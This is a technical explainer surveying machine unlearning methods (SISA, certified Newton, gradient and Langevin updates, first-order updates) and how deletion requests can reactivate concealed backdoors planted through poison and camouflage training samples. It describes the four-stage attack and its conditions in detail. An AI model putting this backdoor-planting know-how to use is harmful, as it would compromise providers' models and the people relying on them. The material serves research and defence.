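# Approximate machine unlearning and the return of concealed backdoors

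## Deletion requests, backdoors and camouflage

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. The field developed around privacy laws that let people ask companies to delete their data. The surest way to comply is to retrain the model from scratch without the records to be deleted, known as the forget set. This is slow and expensive for large models, so researchers have devised approximate methods, which are meant to adjust the existing model until it is close to the one retraining would have produced.

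Deletion requests also let outsiders change a model already in service. An attacker who contributes training data can include some records that teach the model a hidden fault and others that suppress it, and later ask the company to delete the suppressing ones. In experiments, this attack has worked when the company retrained the model. Views differ on what happens if the company uses an approximate method instead. One view is that a faithful approximation must bring the fault back, another is that the methods in practical use are too imprecise to do so, and a third is that approximate updates allow attacks that retraining would not.

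### Why a provider may have to delete from a model

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, and California and Canada have comparable rules. A company can carry out such a request in a database by deleting a row, but this does not remove the record's influence from a model already trained on it. Training uses records to adjust the model's numerical weights, and each update builds on earlier ones, so a record used early in training affects every later update. The model may also have memorised the record closely enough for an outsider to extract it.

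Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on the case. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body responsible for consistent application of the GDPR, states that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant. Where a company has processed data unlawfully, people can ask for deletion under Article 17, and a regulator can order erasure without waiting for a request. The regulator can impose a fine or order the erasure of part of the dataset or of the model itself, and may take into account that the company could retrain instead. The EDPB also lists unlearning techniques among the voluntary steps a company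 can take when people complain that a model reproduces their data, but it does not specify how thorough a removal has to be.

Some companies delete the whole model. In April 2026, Reuters reported in *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* that the facial-recognition company Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid, along with the models trained on them. The US Federal Trade Commission had settled with OkCupid over the 2014 transfer of the photos and had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Deleting a model is simple for a company that can do without it, but a provider that has a model in daily use and keeps receiving deletion requests needs a less expensive method. Some requests have reasons other than privacy law. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) also mentions correcting erroneous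 data and reducing bias.

### Retraining, whole and in shards

To retrain from scratch, the provider removes the forget set and trains a new model from random weights on the retained data, with the same settings as before, so the deleted records do not influence the new model.

Two runs of the same training procedure on the same data usually give different weights, because the starting point and the order of the records are random. Since there is no single correct model to aim for, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define unlearning by comparing two probability distributions over models. The first covers the models that could result from training with a record and then unlearning it, and the second covers the models that could result from training without the record. Unlearning succeeds if the two distributions are identical. Mercuri and colleagues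 state the same requirement for predictions, so that for every input, the outputs of the unlearned model and a retrained one must have the same distribution. Exact unlearning is any method that meets this standard.

Full retraining satisfies a deletion request, but Mercuri and colleagues noted in 2022 that a modern deep-learning model could take several weeks and millions of dollars to train. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain less, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The provider randomly divides the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. Each model then labels a new input, and the provider uses the majority label. When a deletion request arrives, the provider retrains only the model whose shard held the record. With 20 shards, a single request takes about a twentieth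 of the computation of a full retraining.

Slicing reduces retraining a little further. Within a shard, the provider adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice, so retraining can restart from the last copy that predates the deleted record. On average this cuts the work for a single request by at most a third, because a record is equally likely to be in an early or a late slice and the late stages of training use the most data.

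The saving depends on how many requests arrive together. If K requests fall at random on S shards of a dataset with N records, the expected number of records to retrain on is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

The term (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a given shard is unaffected by all K requests. For 20 shards and one request it is 95%, so the provider avoids nearly all the retraining. For 60 requests it is about 5%, and the provider has to retrain almost everything. Bourtoule and colleagues also found in their experiments that the advantage of sharding disappears once the requests exceed about three times the number of shards.

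Accuracy also suffers, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 classes of image, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on public data narrowed such gaps considerably. SISA still offers little when both the model and the deletion are large, which is where approximate methods are appealing.

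Bourtoule and colleagues described unlearning as a problem between an honest provider and users who withdraw their data, and they set poisoning attacks aside. Their definition concerns whether the influence of the forget set is gone and does not address whether the remaining model is safe.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model gives inputs carrying a particular mark, called the trigger, a label the attacker chose, and handles other inputs normally. For example, if the trigger is a small checkerboard pattern in the corner of a picture, a road sign classifier with the backdoor could read ordinary signs correctly but label every sign bearing the pattern as a 20 km/h speed limit.

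The attacker plants the behaviour through poison samples, which are training records that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label. A few are enough because the trigger predicts that label perfectly, so the model learns to use it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that it classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, so that the backdoor works and a provider who tests the model only on ordinary inputs has no reason to suspect it.

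An ordinary backdoor is active as soon as training ends, so the provider has a chance to find it before release. Concealment removes this risk for the attacker, who can also decide when the backdoor becomes active.

### The attack in four stages

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced the general scheme, and *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) applied it to backdoors with a trigger. In this setting, a provider trains a model on data from many contributors, checks it, releases it, and honours deletion requests.

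In the first stage, the attacker poses as an ordinary contributor and submits poison samples together with camouflage samples, which counteract the poison as long as both remain in the training data. In the version of Alam and colleagues, the camouflage samples are images that contain the trigger but keep their true labels, so the model receives conflicting evidence about what the trigger means.

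The provider then trains on all the data and evaluates the model. Clean accuracy is normal and the attack success rate is low, so even a provider who knew the trigger and tried it would see little effect. Automatic backdoor detectors can also pass the model, because they look for signs of an active trigger.

The attacker chooses when to ask the provider to delete the camouflage samples. The request looks to the provider like a contributor withdrawing their data, which the law may entitle them to do. The attacker leaves the poison samples out of the request, so a provider who retrains correctly gets a model trained only on ordinary records and poison.

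In the last stage, the attacker uses the backdoor by presenting inputs with the trigger, and the model returns the attacker's label. In one road-sign experiment by Alam and colleagues, the attack success rate was 99.81% with poison alone, 4.96% with camouflage added, and 99.49% after exact unlearning removed the camouflage.

Di and colleagues used the example of a social media platform that filters images automatically to show why timing matters to an attacker. The attacker could plant a fault that makes the filter classify one offensive picture of a politician as safe, then activate the fault just before an election.

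Di and colleagues assumed that the attacker has knowledge of the model's architecture and the ability to compute gradients on a trained model, which few outsiders have. Alam and colleagues assumed only that the attacker can contribute data and later withdraw it. This much weaker requirement makes the threat harder to dismiss for any provider who trains on public contributions.

Mercuri and colleagues point out that many unlearning methods assume deletion requests are independent of the model, which is false if people ask for deletion after learning how the model has treated them. A concealed attack can succeed even when this assumption holds. In *ReVeil*, for example, the attacker chooses the forget set before the provider has trained any model.

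SISA saves time only over a narrow range of deletion sizes, which Bourtoule and colleagues defended by citing evidence that real requests concern about one record in a million. Di and colleagues used camouflage amounting to 0.6% of the data, or about 300 images, in their main neural-network experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. If those images were scattered at random over 20 shards, deleting them would almost certainly affect every shard. The provider would then have to do a full retraining, and would have every reason to look for a faster update.

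### Why camouflage cancels poison

Di and colleagues show how adding records can undo the effect of other records, using a case simple enough for the effects to cancel exactly.

Suppose that there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and that the model gives each input x a score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. Training adjusts the model to minimise a total loss, and for this argument the loss on each record is linear: −y f(x). It is low when the score and the label agree in sign. Now take a poison sample (x, y) and add a camouflage sample with the same input and the opposite label, (x, −y). Their joint contribution to the total is

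−y f(x) + y f(x) = 0.

This holds for every setting of the weights. With one such twin for each poison sample, the total loss on the full data equals the loss on the ordinary records alone, and the gradients are equal too. Because training follows the gradients, the provider is in effect training on clean data. Removing the twins returns the poison terms −y f(x) to the total, with nothing to offset them.

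Di and colleagues state most of the argument's limits. It requires two classes and a linear loss, and practical classifiers rarely have a linear loss. One image in each pair has a visibly wrong label, which a human checker could catch. A provider can also defeat the attack by discarding any image that appears under both labels. Most training uses small random batches, and a poison sample and its twin may land in different ones, so they cancel only on average.

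Di and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which is linear over part of its range. In one setting, the label-flipped twins restored the correct answer in 71.5% of the cases where the poison had worked. With stronger poison, the figure was 40%. For neural networks with several classes, Di and colleagues used optimisation instead of label flipping to find correctly labelled images that counteract the poison in a similar way. The cancellation there is approximate, and whether it works has to be tested by experiment.

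### A model with one weight

A small numerical example shows how different unlearning methods affect the attack. The model has a single weight w attached to a trigger feature, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so the output for a triggered input is w. An output near +1 means the attacker's label, and one near −1 means the true label. Ordinary records have a trigger feature of 0, so they do not affect w and can be left out of the calculation.

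The attacker submits four poison points labelled +1 and four camouflage points labelled −1. The provider trains with squared loss plus a penalty of w², a common device to keep weights small:

L(w) = 4(w − 1)² + 4(w + 1)² + w².

The minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

8(w − 1) + 8(w + 1) + 2w = 18w = 0, so w = 0.

The trained model ignores the trigger. If the provider now deletes the four camouflage points and retrains, the first and last terms of the loss remain:

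8(w − 1) + 2w = 10w − 8 = 0, so w = 4/5 = 0.8.

Retraining after all four camouflage points are deleted restores the backdoor, with w = 0.8. Only the penalty keeps w from reaching 1. Deleting some of the points restores the backdoor partially. With c camouflage points left, retraining gives w = (4 − c)/(5 + c), which is 0.125 after one deletion and 0.5 after three.

Squared loss differs slightly from the linear loss in the earlier argument because only its linear terms cancel. The poison contributes −8w and the camouflage +8w, but each group also contributes 4w², and these add up. Camouflage therefore holds the weight at zero and also makes the loss rise more steeply on either side. The second derivative is 18 with camouflage and 10 without. An unlearning method that relies on the curvature of the loss has to account for that difference.

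The example is also simpler than a neural network in that its loss has a single minimum, so retraining always gives 0.8. Retraining a network can give any of a range of models, and unlearning is judged against that whole range.

### Where the question comes from

Di and colleagues tested their attack mainly against full retraining, because they considered it the ideal that other methods try to match. They tried only one approximate method, amnesiac unlearning, and reported that the attack still worked. Most other approximate methods required strong mathematical assumptions or more memory than they had. They expected the attack to succeed against any approximate method that comes with a proof, since such a method is designed to produce a model statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one. Their experiments covered a related kind of attack, in which the model misclassifies one particular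 image chosen in advance. They left backdoors with a trigger to future work.

Alam and colleagues tested an attack with a trigger, but they removed the camouflage with a simple version of SISA, an exact unlearning method. They wrote that they believed the attack could also work with approximate unlearning, for much the same reason.

Both expectations are based on the model that approximate unlearning aims for, but the attacker's success depends on the model it actually produces. In the one-weight example, the provider's model starts at w = 0 and the target is 0.8. Suppose the other weights contribute −0.5 to the output for some image, which favours the true label. With the trigger added, the retrained model gives 0.3 and the attack succeeds. An approximate update that reached only w = 0.3 would give −0.2, and the image would keep its true label.

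## Approximate unlearning methods that come with a proof

In the one-weight example, an approximate update could stop at 0.3 when retraining would have reached 0.8. Certified unlearning methods are approximate methods with a proven limit on how far the updated model can differ from a retrained one. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so the limit applies to the probabilities of their possible outcomes. Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), set how strict the limit is.

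### The definition

Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, D∖F for the retained data and A for the provider's randomised training algorithm. The unlearning method, U, starts from the trained model A(D). Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call a removal certified if, for every set T of possible models,

P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ

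and

P[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] + δ.

The definition compares the updated model with the model that the same randomised training algorithm would return if it ran on the retained data alone. T can stand for any property of a model, such as misreading a particular stop sign. Epsilon limits the ratio between the two models' probabilities of having property T, and delta allows that limit to fail for some events of low probability, as *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains. The ratio can be at most about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1. The limit at ε = 1 is fairly loose. If half of all retraining runs produced a model with property T, an update certified at ε = 1 could produce one anywhere from 18% to 82% of the time.

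Most definitions require both inequalities, but some require only one. Suppose retraining gives model X or model Y with equal chance, and an unlearning method always gives X. The first inequality holds at ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), because the method gives X twice as often as retraining does. The second fails at every ε when δ is below ½, because retraining gives Y half the time and the method never does. In *Langevin Unlearning*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier definition for requiring only one inequality, and add that it did not compare the updated model with retraining at all.

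Definitions also vary in what they count as the retrained model. In *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021), it is the result of retraining on D∖F and then running the unlearning method with nothing to delete. Both models being compared therefore receive the same noise, so training itself needs no added randomness. However, the certificate then measures closeness to a noisy retrained model, which may be worse than an ordinary retrained one.

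Some papers also relax the requirement that the inequalities hold for every dataset. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) requires them to hold only for a set of datasets that occurs with probability at least 1 − φ, where φ is small. This is reasonable for data drawn at random, but it gives less assurance when an attacker has written part of the dataset.

Updated weights can lie close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give an example in which each record has a feature that no other record has. If a record was never in the data, the weight on its feature is exactly zero, so even a tiny non-zero weight after unlearning shows that the record was there. Certified methods therefore add enough random noise to hide the remaining difference.

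The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for training models so that no single record can noticeably change the distribution of the result. A model trained this way needs no update when someone withdraws a record, but the protection usually reduces accuracy a lot. Certified unlearning aims to preserve more accuracy by updating the model when a deletion request arrives.

### Removal by a Newton step

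Guo and colleagues designed their method for linear classifiers, which score an input by a weighted sum of its features. The provider chooses the weights w that minimise

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + b·w.

The first term adds up the losses on the n training records. Each loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The second term penalises large weights and curves upwards everywhere, so the total has a single minimum. The last term uses a vector b, which the provider draws at random before training, to tilt the bowl slightly in a random direction.

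At the trained weights w*, the gradient of the whole loss is zero. Let Δ be the forget set's part of that gradient, including its share of the penalty. The gradient of the remaining loss must then be −Δ. Let H be the Hessian of the remaining loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. Newton's method replaces the loss with a quadratic that has this gradient and curvature, and moves to the minimum of the quadratic:

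w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

We can check this by hand with the one-weight model from the previous section. With poison and camouflage both present, the trained weight is w = 0. Deleting the camouflage leaves the loss 4(w − 1)² + w², which has gradient −8 and curvature 10 at w = 0. One Newton step gives 0 + 8/10 = 0.8, which is exactly the weight that retraining gives. If the provider mistakenly used the curvature of the full data, which is 18, the step would reach only 8/18 ≈ 0.44.

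The step is exact because the squared loss is quadratic, so its curvature is the same everywhere. Guo and colleagues make the same point about least-squares regression, where their method achieves ε = 0 without noise.

Many classifiers use the logistic loss instead, which is ln(1 + e^(−yw)) for a triggered point in the example. Its curvature is greatest at w = 0 and declines as the model becomes more confident. If logistic losses replace the squared ones, the trained weight is still 0, but after the deletion the gradient there is −2 and the curvature is 3. A Newton step then gives 0.667, while retraining gives 0.675. The gap depends on the penalty, whose curvature is constant. With a penalty of 0.1w² instead of w², the step gives 1.67 and retraining gives 2.13.

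The remaining loss still slopes at the point where the step ends. Guo and colleagues call this slope the gradient residual. In the logistic example its size is 0.024 with the stronger penalty and 0.30 with the weaker one. For a single deletion, they prove that it is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where C is the largest gradient any record can have and γ limits how quickly the curvature changes. The bound falls as the dataset grows and rises steeply as the penalty weakens.

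### How the noise hides the remainder, and when it runs out

The random vector b makes it possible to certify removal when the residual is small. If the step ends at a point where the residual is u, that point is the exact minimum of a slightly different loss, with b − u in place of b. Retraining could therefore have produced the same weights from a different random draw. If the distribution of b is wide compared with u, the two draws are almost equally likely, and ε limits the ratio between their likelihoods.

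For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the certificate holds as long as the residual is no larger than

σε / c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

This limits how large a residual the provider can leave. With δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so at ε = 1 the limit is about 0.23σ. If σ = 1 in the logistic example, a residual of 0.024 is within the limit, but one of 0.30 exceeds it.

Residuals accumulate over successive deletions because each Newton step starts where the last one stopped. The provider keeps a running total of upper bounds on them. If the next deletion would take the total over the budget, the noise could no longer hide the difference, so the provider has to retrain from scratch with a new b. Deleting many records in one step saves computation but uses the budget faster, since the bound then grows roughly with the square of the number of records. A larger σ increases the budget but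 lowers accuracy.

In practice, the provider can calculate a bound from the actual data. Guo and colleagues found this bound to be several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, though still far larger than the true residual. Some records also require larger updates to remove than others. In a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits needed the largest updates and typical ones the smallest.

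Their largest test used a million scene photographs. A network trained on public images turned each photograph into features, and only the linear classifiers on top needed a certificate. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%, but the model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, and training took 124 seconds.

They also tested the method without public data, using images of house numbers. They trained the feature network with differential privacy and applied Newton steps only to the final layer. At ε of about 0.1, with support for ten removals, this gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

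The method is hard to extend to large networks because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it is much harder than storing it. The proof also requires a convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

### Removal by gradient steps

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) avoids using the Hessian by continuing ordinary training. After a deletion, the provider starts from the previous weights and takes a few steps of gradient descent on the retained data, then adds Gaussian noise to every weight before publishing the model.

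A few gradient steps are enough because the trained weights start close to the new minimum. Suppose every record's loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least m, and its gradient is never longer than L. Then deleting one of n records moves the minimum by at most 2L/(mn). If the curvature also never exceeds M, each gradient step multiplies the remaining distance by at most (M − m)/(M + m). The provider can use these bounds to calculate how far the weights could still be from the new minimum, and therefore how much noise is needed to hide the difference.

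The same method applies to the one-weight model. With an unlearning rate (step size) of 0.05, gradient descent on the retained data moves the weight from 0 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, halving the distance to 0.8 at each step. A provider who stops early has to add more noise to get the same certificate.

Neel and colleagues express the reduction in accuracy as a bound on the extra training loss. The bound is proportional to d/(ε²n²), where d is the number of weights, and falls exponentially with the number of gradient steps. Tightening ε from 1 to 0.1 therefore multiplies the bound by 100. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the provider can add a penalty on large weights, which reduces accuracy further.

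The basic certificate from Neel and colleagues covers only the model that the provider publishes. The provider may privately keep the weights without the added noise as a better starting point for the next deletion, and these weights can still contain information about deleted records. Neel and colleagues call unlearning perfect if the saved weights also meet the certificate's standard. They achieve this for strongly convex losses, with somewhat more computation per deletion, but not for convex losses in general.

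### Deletions that damage accuracy on new data

The proofs of Guo and colleagues and of Neel and colleagues concern the loss on the retained training data. Sekhari and colleagues ask how many records a provider can delete before the model does badly on new data, and show with a simple example that a model can fit the retained data well but do worse on new data. Suppose a model estimates an average from 100 records, half of them 0 and half of them 1. Someone asks to delete 20 of the 1s. The provider can subtract them exactly, with ε = δ = 0, and gets 30/80 = 0.375. This is the correct average of the retained data, but the person who chose the deletions has moved the estimate away from the true value of 0.5.

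Sekhari and colleagues prove that, for some learning tasks, no certified method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data and stay accurate, even with access to all the remaining data.

One method uses a Newton step with added noise and does not need the training data at the time of deletion. During training, the provider saves the Hessian of the full loss. To delete records, the provider subtracts the forget set's contribution from the Hessian, takes the Newton step and adds Gaussian noise to the weights. For m deletions out of n records, the updated weights lie within a distance proportional to m²/n² of the retrained weights, so the noise can be small when the forget set is a small part of the data. The proof assumes strong convexity, bounded gradients and slowly changing curvature. Adding a penalty to the loss extends it to other convex losses.

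The number of records that the provider can delete while keeping the expected loss within 0.01 of the best possible is at least proportional to

n√ε / (d ln(1/δ))^(1/4).

Differential privacy alone allows a number of deletions proportional to n/√d for n records and d weights, leaving out ε, δ and logarithmic factors. With 50,000 records and 10,000 weights, and ignoring all constants, that is about 500 deletions, compared with about 5,000 for the method of Sekhari and colleagues. Their paper left some uncertainty about the exact limits of the differential privacy approach, which Huang and Canonne (2023) resolved in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*. Later, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, gave a method for which the number of deletions it can handle does not shrink as the number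 of weights grows.

### Noisy training from the start

In Langevin unlearning, Chien and colleagues add noise at every step of both training and unlearning. Each step moves the weights down the gradient, adds a random Gaussian displacement and, if the weights have gone outside a fixed ball, projects them back into it. The noise keeps changing the weights, but after enough steps their probability distribution settles. Chien and colleagues prove that each dataset has only one such final distribution, even when the loss is not convex.

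After a deletion, the provider continues the same noisy steps on the remaining data, which moves the distribution of the weights towards the one that retraining would give. In the one-weight model, the trained weight would be distributed around 0, and the noisy steps would move the whole distribution towards 0.8.

Chien and colleagues measure the distance between the two distributions by the Rényi divergence. For distributions P and Q and a number α greater than 1,

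D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over models drawn from Q. The formula averages a power of the probability ratio, so large ratios count heavily, and more heavily as α increases. Chien and colleagues take the larger of D_α(P‖Q) and D_α(Q‖P), which makes their certificate hold in both directions, and it can be converted into the usual (ε, δ) form.

If the distance is ε₀ before unlearning, then after K noisy steps it is at most

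ε₀ × exp(−(R₀ + R₁ + … + R_(K−1))/α),

where each R is a positive rate that depends on the problem. Unlearning has a head start over retraining, because for a single deleted record ε₀ is of order 1/n², while retraining from an arbitrary starting point may begin much further away.

The theory assumes a smooth loss, whose gradient changes at a limited rate, and a technical condition on the final distribution called a log-Sobolev inequality. For non-convex losses, some constants in the formula are unknown or can be estimated only loosely, so a provider could not calculate how many steps to take. Chien and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on logistic regression, where they report a better balance of accuracy, privacy and computation than the method of Neel and colleagues achieves. Their method was still not practical for deep networks.

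### How far the proofs reach for deep networks

The loss of a deep network has many minima, and retraining could end near a different one than the old model did. A Newton step may not move toward any minimum, because the curvature can be negative in some directions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to make models forget, lists several attempts to extend certificates to deep networks. Most rely on noisy fine-tuning, and some use approximate Newton steps, sometimes without building the full Hessian.

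In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier proofs for non-convex losses all assumed smoothness, which excludes networks with some common activation functions. Several of these proofs also required the provider to know constants that nobody can calculate for a modern network, and one by Allouah and colleagues assumed a single best model. Koloskova and colleagues claim theirs is the first certified method that works for any non-convex loss.

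The provider first shrinks the weight vector, if necessary, to a length of at most C₀, then runs a series of training steps on only the retained data. At each step, it clips the gradient to a length of at most C₁, uses it to update the weights with step size γ, and adds Gaussian noise.

The certificate comes from comparing this run with a hypothetical second run that starts from a model retrained without the forget set. After the initial shrinking, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs then use the same data, and clipping ensures that each step pushes them at most 2γC₁ further apart. The noise gradually makes the two runs indistinguishable. The proof does not depend on the shape of the loss, so it applies to any network.

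The guarantee requires a great deal of noise. With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula gives a standard deviation of about 194 on every weight if all the noise is added at once, in a model whose entire weight vector has a length of at most 20. The simplified formula of Koloskova and colleagues gives about 29 per step if the noise is spread over 200 steps.

They use a tighter calculation in practice, and can also shrink the weights at each step so that the old model fades faster. In the run they describe in most detail, each step halved the old weights. After 30 steps, their direct contribution was about a billionth of what it had been, and accuracy had dropped almost to zero.

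The provider then repairs the model by ordinary training on the retained data. This does not weaken the certificate, because the training does not use the forget set. However, the retained data would include any poison samples. In that run, after about one pass through the data, the model overtook one retrained from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that some useful information from the old model survives the noise. But so little of the old weights remains that it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from that information and how much from a good starting point for training.

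The main tests used small networks, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, and a random 10% of the data as the forget set. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the certified CIFAR-10 model reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while retraining took 18. Reaching 50% took 23 passes, compared with 30 for retraining. The time saved thus outweighs the accuracy lost, but the saving shrinks as the target accuracy rises, and 50% is modest for a ten-class task.

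Accuracy was better with ResNet-18, a larger network pretrained on public images. Koloskova and colleagues froze the pretrained part and certified only a new three-layer section on top. This reached 85% on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A differentially private version never got above 20% within 50 passes, even at ε = 50, which is too large to guarantee much privacy.

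These results make a certificate feasible for a provider who adapts a public network with a small amount of private data. They do not extend to a large network in which every layer was trained on contributors' records. Koloskova and colleagues warn that noise does more harm as the number of weights grows.

### Deleting without the training data

Most certified methods use the retained data during unlearning, but a provider may no longer have it. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with surrogate data that resembles the original. The provider estimates the full Hessian from the surrogate, subtracts the forget set's part and takes a Newton step. The provider doesn't have to estimate the gradient, because at the trained weights the retained data's gradient is the negative of the forget set's. The amount of noise added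 depends on the statistical distance between the surrogate and the original data.

The proof requires strong convexity, so it does not cover deep networks. It also requires the provider to know the statistical distance, which is difficult without the original data. Basaran and colleagues offer a way to estimate the distance but acknowledge that using an estimate may weaken the guarantee.

The surrogate may also lack the trigger. In the one-weight model, a good surrogate would give a curvature of 18, from which the provider subtracts the camouflage's 8 to get 10 and the correct answer of 0.8. If the surrogate held only ordinary images, the provider would measure only the penalty's curvature of 2. Subtracting 8 gives −6, and the step moves the weight to −1.33, in the opposite direction from the retrained model. The proof does not cover this case, because its bound makes sense only if the guaranteed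 curvature of the whole dataset exceeds that of the forget set.

A provider with neither the original data nor a substitute has only the model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that these are not always enough, because different datasets can produce the same trained model yet require very different models after the same deletion.

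In the one-weight model, training with four poison and four camouflage points gives a weight of 0, and deleting the four camouflage points should raise it to 0.8. Training with eight of each also gives a weight of 0, but deleting four camouflage points should raise it only to 8/26 ≈ 0.31. A provider who sees just the weight and the four deleted points cannot tell which answer is right. Radić and colleagues conclude that a model built for this kind of unlearning may have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinarily trained model does. The Hessian that Sekhari and colleagues save would be enough to distinguish these two cases, since it is 18 in the first and 34 in the second.

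## Approximate unlearning methods without a proof

A provider can seldom certify unlearning in a large network whose layers were all trained on contributors' records. The usual alternatives estimate how removing the forget set would change the weights and apply that change to the existing model, with no proven limit on the error. Some need the full training data for this estimate, while others need only the forget set. Several also have an unlearning rate, which the provider has to choose without knowing what weights retraining would have produced.

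### The first-order update

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, designed their updates to correct records as well as delete them. If a leaked home address appears in the training data, for example, the provider can replace each affected record z with a corrected copy z̃. The first-order update changes the weights by

−τ × (Σ∇ℓ(z̃) − Σ∇ℓ(z)),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one record at the trained weights and τ is the unlearning rate. This lowers the loss on the corrected copies and raises it on the originals. When the provider deletes records outright there are no copies, and the update is τ × Σ∇ℓ(z), a single step up the slope of the forget set's loss. It requires only the affected records, so it is fast and remains possible after the rest of the data is gone.

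In the one-weight model, the camouflage loss has a gradient of 8 at w = 0, so an update with rate τ moves the weight to 8τ. A rate of 0.025 gives 0.2, a quarter of the way to the retrained value of 0.8. A rate of 0.1 gives the retrained value, and a rate of 0.2 overshoots to 1.6. For an image whose other features contribute −0.5, the outputs with the trigger at these three rates are −0.3, 0.3 and 1.1. The backdoor fails on that image at the lowest rate and works at the other two. At the highest rate, it is stronger than it would be after retraining.

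The rate of 0.1 is right because the correct step is the gradient divided by the curvature, and the loss on the retained data has a curvature of 10. A network's loss has different curvatures in different directions. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1,000 in another, the correct rates are 0.1 and 0.001. Using 0.1 for both makes the step 100 times too long in the steeper direction, and using 0.001 for both covers 1% of the distance in the flatter one.

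### Choosing the rate

Warnecke and colleagues say that the provider must calibrate the rate using some measure of whether the unlearning has worked. In one experiment, they inserted an invented telephone number into the text of *Alice in Wonderland* and trained a language model with 3.3 million weights on it. They measured success by exposure, which compares how readily the model produces the number with how readily it produces other sequences of the same length. The first-order update brought exposure close to zero, about a thousand times faster than retraining. One pass of ordinary training on the corrected text left average exposure between 31 and 57, depending on the length of the number, and an outsider could still have extracted the number.

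The researchers could calibrate the rate this way because they knew which number to look for. A provider who deletes camouflage does not know that there is a trigger, so they have to set the rate by another measure, such as clean accuracy. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024), a study of concealed backdoors, looked for suitable rates by deleting random clean images from a CIFAR-10 model. Clean accuracy held up at first-order rates of up to about 0.0001.

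Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design*, used a first-order rate of 0.025, which is 250 times as high. The two rates may be closer than they look, because the same rate produces a smaller update when a method averages the gradients than when it sums them. For the 250 images they deleted from CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.025 on the average is equivalent to 0.0001 on the sum.

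Even so, their first-order update lowered clean accuracy from 93.35% to 83.24% when deleting half a percent of the training data. Deleting an equal number of ordinary images had a comparable effect, so the camouflage was not the main cause. With SISA, which retrains the affected parts, accuracy fell by only about half a point. The update evidently changed the model in ways that deleting those images would not justify.

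The two studies also applied the update differently. Huang and colleagues replaced each deleted image with an altered copy, as in the original formula, while Zhao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the deleted images. The choice of copy affects how far the update moves the weights. In the one-weight model, copies that kept the trigger at half strength would have a gradient of 4 at w = 0, and the update would move the weight to 4τ, half as far as outright deletion does.

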